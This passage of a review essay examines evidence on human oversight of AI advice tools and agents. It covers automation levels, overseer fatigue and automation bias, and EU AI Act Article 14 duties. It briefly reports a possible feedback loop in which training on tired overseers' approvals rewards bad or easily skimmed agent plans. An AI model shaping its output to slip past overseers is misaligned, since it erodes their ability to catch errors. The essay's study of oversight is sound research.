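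Srivastava and colleagues measured awareness indirectly, by how often people agreed with the AI before seeing its recommendation. This works badly when the AI is often wrong. If a person is right with probability *a*, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, they agree with it in

0.6*a* + 0.4(1 − *a*) = 0.4 + 0.2*a*

of cases. Someone who guesses agrees with it 50% of the time, and someone who is always right agrees 60% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that they could not verify awareness in every group. They inferred it from better performance, on the grounds that successful teams share an understanding of their task, but people may simply have done better because they could see the weather.

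The 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 has been cited in a warning that people often can't find out why an AI made a disastrous suggestion. The crew were managing a descent, not assessing an AI's recommendation, so the crash is poor evidence about recommender systems.

CIEHF's *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI* (2021), a white paper from the British professional body for human factors, applies situation awareness to medical AI more cautiously. Many of the systems it discusses diagnose from images, but it considers the whole clinic, where conditions change during the day even though a retinal photograph does not. In its example from Thailand, an AI for diabetic eye disease rejected photographs that human readers could still interpret, and slow internet connections caused backlogs. Staff need to keep track of such problems, so situation awareness applies better to the clinic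 than to a single diagnosis.

### Choosing a middle level of automation

Two of the sources cited here come close to claiming that an intermediate level of automation is always safest for advice tools, though none makes that claim outright. Holmberg and colleagues recommend lower levels when the aim is to support a person's reasoning, citing Bainbridge and Endsley on how automation changes the human role. They make an exception for urgent or low-stakes decisions.

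*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* offers a scoring sheet for deciding whether an AI should do a task alone, support a person's decision, or work back and forth with the person. It cites the 2014 meta-analysis for the claims that automating decisions causes more trouble than automating other stages and that people who stay involved in decisions recover better when automation fails.

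The researchers tried the scoring sheet on nine scientific tasks. One criterion is how much the world changes during the task, and another is whether the worker needs to know what happens in it. Because the sheet adds up the scores, a need for awareness adds two points even when nothing changes. Copying a specimen's label into a database gets those two points, although the label doesn't change. The points made little difference, since that task scored 25 in total and the only task that seemed suitable for full automation scored 16. The advice to keep a person involved therefore rests mostly on other criteria.

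The 2014 meta-analysis found drawbacks at every level of automation, so a middle level is a compromise and may not be the best level. The table uses invented figures to show two ways performance could fall when an aid fails.

| Degree of automation | Correct when the aid works | Correct when it fails: steady loss | Correct when it fails: sudden loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Middle | 80% | 55% | 68% |
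| High | 90% | 40% | 40% |

If the loss is steady, the middle level scores halfway between the other two, so it cannot beat both. If the loss is sudden, the middle level is best when the aid fails in 26% to 83% of cases. If errors during a failure are weighted ten times as heavily as other errors, that range becomes 3% to 33%.

The case for a middle level of automation therefore depends on harm rising sharply somewhere above it. The meta-analysis reported such a rise once automation selects actions, but it had little evidence on return-to-manual performance. The icing experiment with pilots is better evidence of a rise when the advice is wrong, since inaccurate recommendations did more harm than inaccurate information. Designers of advice tools can reasonably cite that result as a reason to show evidence instead of an answer, but they have much less basis for expecting this to help people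 when the tool stops working.

### The argument that agents degrade their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who approve an AI agent's actions over a long period become less aware of what it is doing, less critical and less skilled, which makes them less likely to catch its next error. The argument draws on three bodies of research, which support different parts of it.

The first is research on supervisory control. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare events in which they are most needed. Mitchell and colleagues also cite Endsley and Kiris's experiment and a 2013 study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. This work supports the claim that overseers may be unprepared when an agent fails. It gives less support to the claim that they get worse over time, because losing track of one run does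 not necessarily make someone worse at following the next.

The evidence on bias comes from studies of one-shot advice. Mitchell and colleagues cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on overreliance. They also cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen for the finding that people agree with an AI more often if they see its decision before forming their own. An agent's request for approval is much like advice, so people probably approve some bad requests for the same reasons. But people bring this tendency to the task, and it may be just as strong on the first day as after a year.

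Only the research on skill loss deals directly with decline, and it is the weakest of the three. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on the Polish colonoscopy study, which had no comparison group, and the later Norwegian trial found no significant loss. The skill is also finding growths rather than checking an AI, though the two overlap because a doctor who can't find a growth unaided won't notice that the AI has missed it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kosmyna and others that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI, but brain measurements taken during assisted writing can't show how well those people would later detect an error.

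So there is fairly good evidence that overseers can be inattentive and too trusting, but little evidence that overseeing agents makes them progressively worse.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself, because developers train some systems on users' approvals. Suppose an alert overseer approves 90% of an agent's good plans and 20% of its bad ones, while a tired overseer approves 95% and 80%. The gap between the approval rates shrinks from 70 percentage points to 15, so training on the tired overseer's approvals does much less to discourage bad plans. It may also reward plans that are easy to skim. The arithmetic is sound if developers use approvals this way, but Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility. They suggest looking for it by checking whether an agent's style changes as its overseer tires.

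### Objections and replies

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They call the effort of judging a returned document "not comparable" to that of staying aware of a plan as it runs. They also cite reports from users who struggle to stay attentive, including a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post, and argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt.

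The user reports are weak evidence of how common the problem is. The comparison with search engines is stronger, but it also creates a problem for the argument it is meant to support. If judging one document is so different from supervising a running plan, then experiments on single answers are also less relevant to agents.

People who miss errors when checking a single answer will plausibly miss even more when supervising an agent, which is harder, although an agent's work sometimes gives extra clues, such as a program that crashes. It is less plausible that remedies carry over, because a technique that helps with one answer on a screen may not be enough when the situation is harder to follow.

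Another objection is that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that explanations can mislead people and that tired people may not read them. No display can fix long shifts or a poor match between the overseer and the job, so they also want employers to provide breaks, rotation and practice without AI. This reply doesn't depend on their claim about decline, since a tired overseer needs a break whether or not months of oversight have made them worse at the job.

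The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers learn to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also argue that training on human preferences can't replace oversight if people prefer confident, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical. This argument is stronger if the feedback loop is real, but it doesn't depend on the loop, because even alert people may prefer an answer that is easy to accept.

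### Carrying remedies over to running systems

Mitchell and colleagues propose measures to keep overseers engaged with a running agent, including having users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. They say this prevents anchoring, the pull of a suggestion on a person's judgment, and cite Buçinca and colleagues' work on single decisions. That work supports a weaker claim, that such techniques can reduce overreliance. Mitchell and colleagues don't claim that this technique alone preserves situation awareness.

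If an agent takes 120 steps and asks for approval at four of them, answering first can help only at those four. Suppose that at step 90 the agent asks to delete a folder it created at step 40. To form a view, the user has to find out what is in the folder and whether later steps depend on it. Answering first may therefore make people think harder about an approval without helping them follow the work between approvals.

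A study of pilots also suggests caution about using designs for AI advice in tasks that change over time. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared AI that recommends a decision with AI that supports pilots continuously as they work towards one. Pilots were no faster with recommendations alone than with continuous support, and tended to be slower. But continuous support was sensitive to disruptions between normal flight and abnormal situations, which is when a pilot's role changes.

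Mitchell and colleagues also suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and shows all its changes together. This makes supervision more like a series of separate judgments, so findings on one-shot advice should apply better. Batch review works only if the changes can wait. But Mitchell and colleagues also argue that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch an agent's errors, some of which can't be undone by the time anyone sees the result.

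A more direct way to test oversight is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the user catches them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on airport screening, where software adds images of threats to X-rays of bags. Planted errors show how people handle wrong output on the job. They also make errors more frequent, which might itself make people more careful. But catching a planted error doesn't show that someone could take over from the agent. To test that, an employer would have to stop the agent halfway through a task and ask the user to finish it.

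### What "in the loop" leaves out

Reports and policies often describe all of these arrangements as having a "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* criticises the phrase for suggesting safety without specifying what the person does. Under a typical definition it gives, an AI system keeps human input in its decisions "at some level", which would cover both a pilot flying an aircraft and a clerk who only clicks "approve".

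*Humanwashing* argues that decision systems lack the feedback of a control loop, in which a person's instructions change the next readings. The phrase "human in the loop" therefore takes its idea of control from machines that people actually steer. The criticism applies well to separate judgments but less well to agents, because a user's correction can change what an agent does next.

*Humanwashing* also cites a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This is a good reason not to assume that adding a person improves a system, but it doesn't mean that people do worse with AI than without it. In the earlier model of reliance, people with an AI could do better than people alone and still do worse than the AI.

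*Humanwashing* points out that some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". An organisation may therefore avoid the corresponding duties by adding a person to the process, even if that person rarely changes a decision.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which a person is in the loop only if the system needs their approval for every action and works slowly enough for them to know its state and evaluate each proposal. It recommends this arrangement for separate actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. By this standard, someone who approves an agent's request without knowing what it has already done is not in the loop.

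### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended in July 2026, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

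Article 14 covers following wrong outputs and monitoring a running system separately, so evidence on one is not enough for the other. The table lists what a provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", and the additional rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a distance. The last column is an inference from the experiments described so far and is not part of the law.

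| Provision | Main concern | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a): understand the system's limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | Monitoring | Whether people notice rare, unannounced faults during normal use, and how soon |
| 4(b): remain aware of automation bias | Wrong outputs | Accuracy when the output is wrong, compared with unaided people on the same cases |
| 4(c): interpret the output correctly | Wrong outputs | What people think an output means, and whether they notice when the evidence contradicts it |
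| 4(d): disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | Wrong outputs and unaided work | How often people override right and wrong outputs, and how well they work without the system |
| 4(e): intervene or stop the system | Intervening | How long people take to step in, what harm occurs first, and whether the system stops safely |
| 5: two people verify a biometric identification | Wrong outputs | How often both people confirm a false match |

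The AI Act's duty on automation bias is weaker than it seems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) emphasises that overseers need only be able to "remain aware" of the tendency, and notes that it is the only psychological bias the Act names. A training quiz could show that the provider had met the wording of this duty, but an overseer could describe automation bias perfectly in the quiz and still accept a wrong diagnosis. Only a test that includes wrong outputs could show whether awareness protects anybody.

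Paragraph 4(d) covers more than wrong outputs. An overseer who decides not to use the system may have to do its task by hand, as people do after a breakdown. A bank employee who hasn't assessed a loan unaided for two years has the right to ignore the AI's rating but may no longer be good at making their own. To find out whether this is a problem, researchers would need to measure the effect of long use on people's ability to do the task unaided.

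The duties to monitor and intervene are closest to supervisory control. The law requires a stop button or something similar that brings the system to "a safe state". A program that ranks job applicants can simply stop, but an AI that controls a continuous process may need another controller or a person to take over for it to stop safely. Evidence for such a system should come from people who have to intervene while the process is running.

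*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers tests that range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists but can't show whether an overseer would press it in time, so the more expensive tests make most sense where a late response could do serious harm.

The rule on biometric identification is the closest to the face-matching study. It requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If, for example, two people each wrongly confirm 40% of false matches and their errors are independent, they will both confirm only 16% of them.

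But people tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. If half the false matches are easy and each person confirms 10% of them, while half are hard and each person confirms 70%, each person still confirms 40% overall. Both people would then confirm 25% of the false matches, compared with 16% if their errors were independent, so a second person still helps, but less. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues tested people only one at a time. To measure the rule's protection, researchers would have to give the same false matches, including hard ones, to two people who can't see each other's answers.
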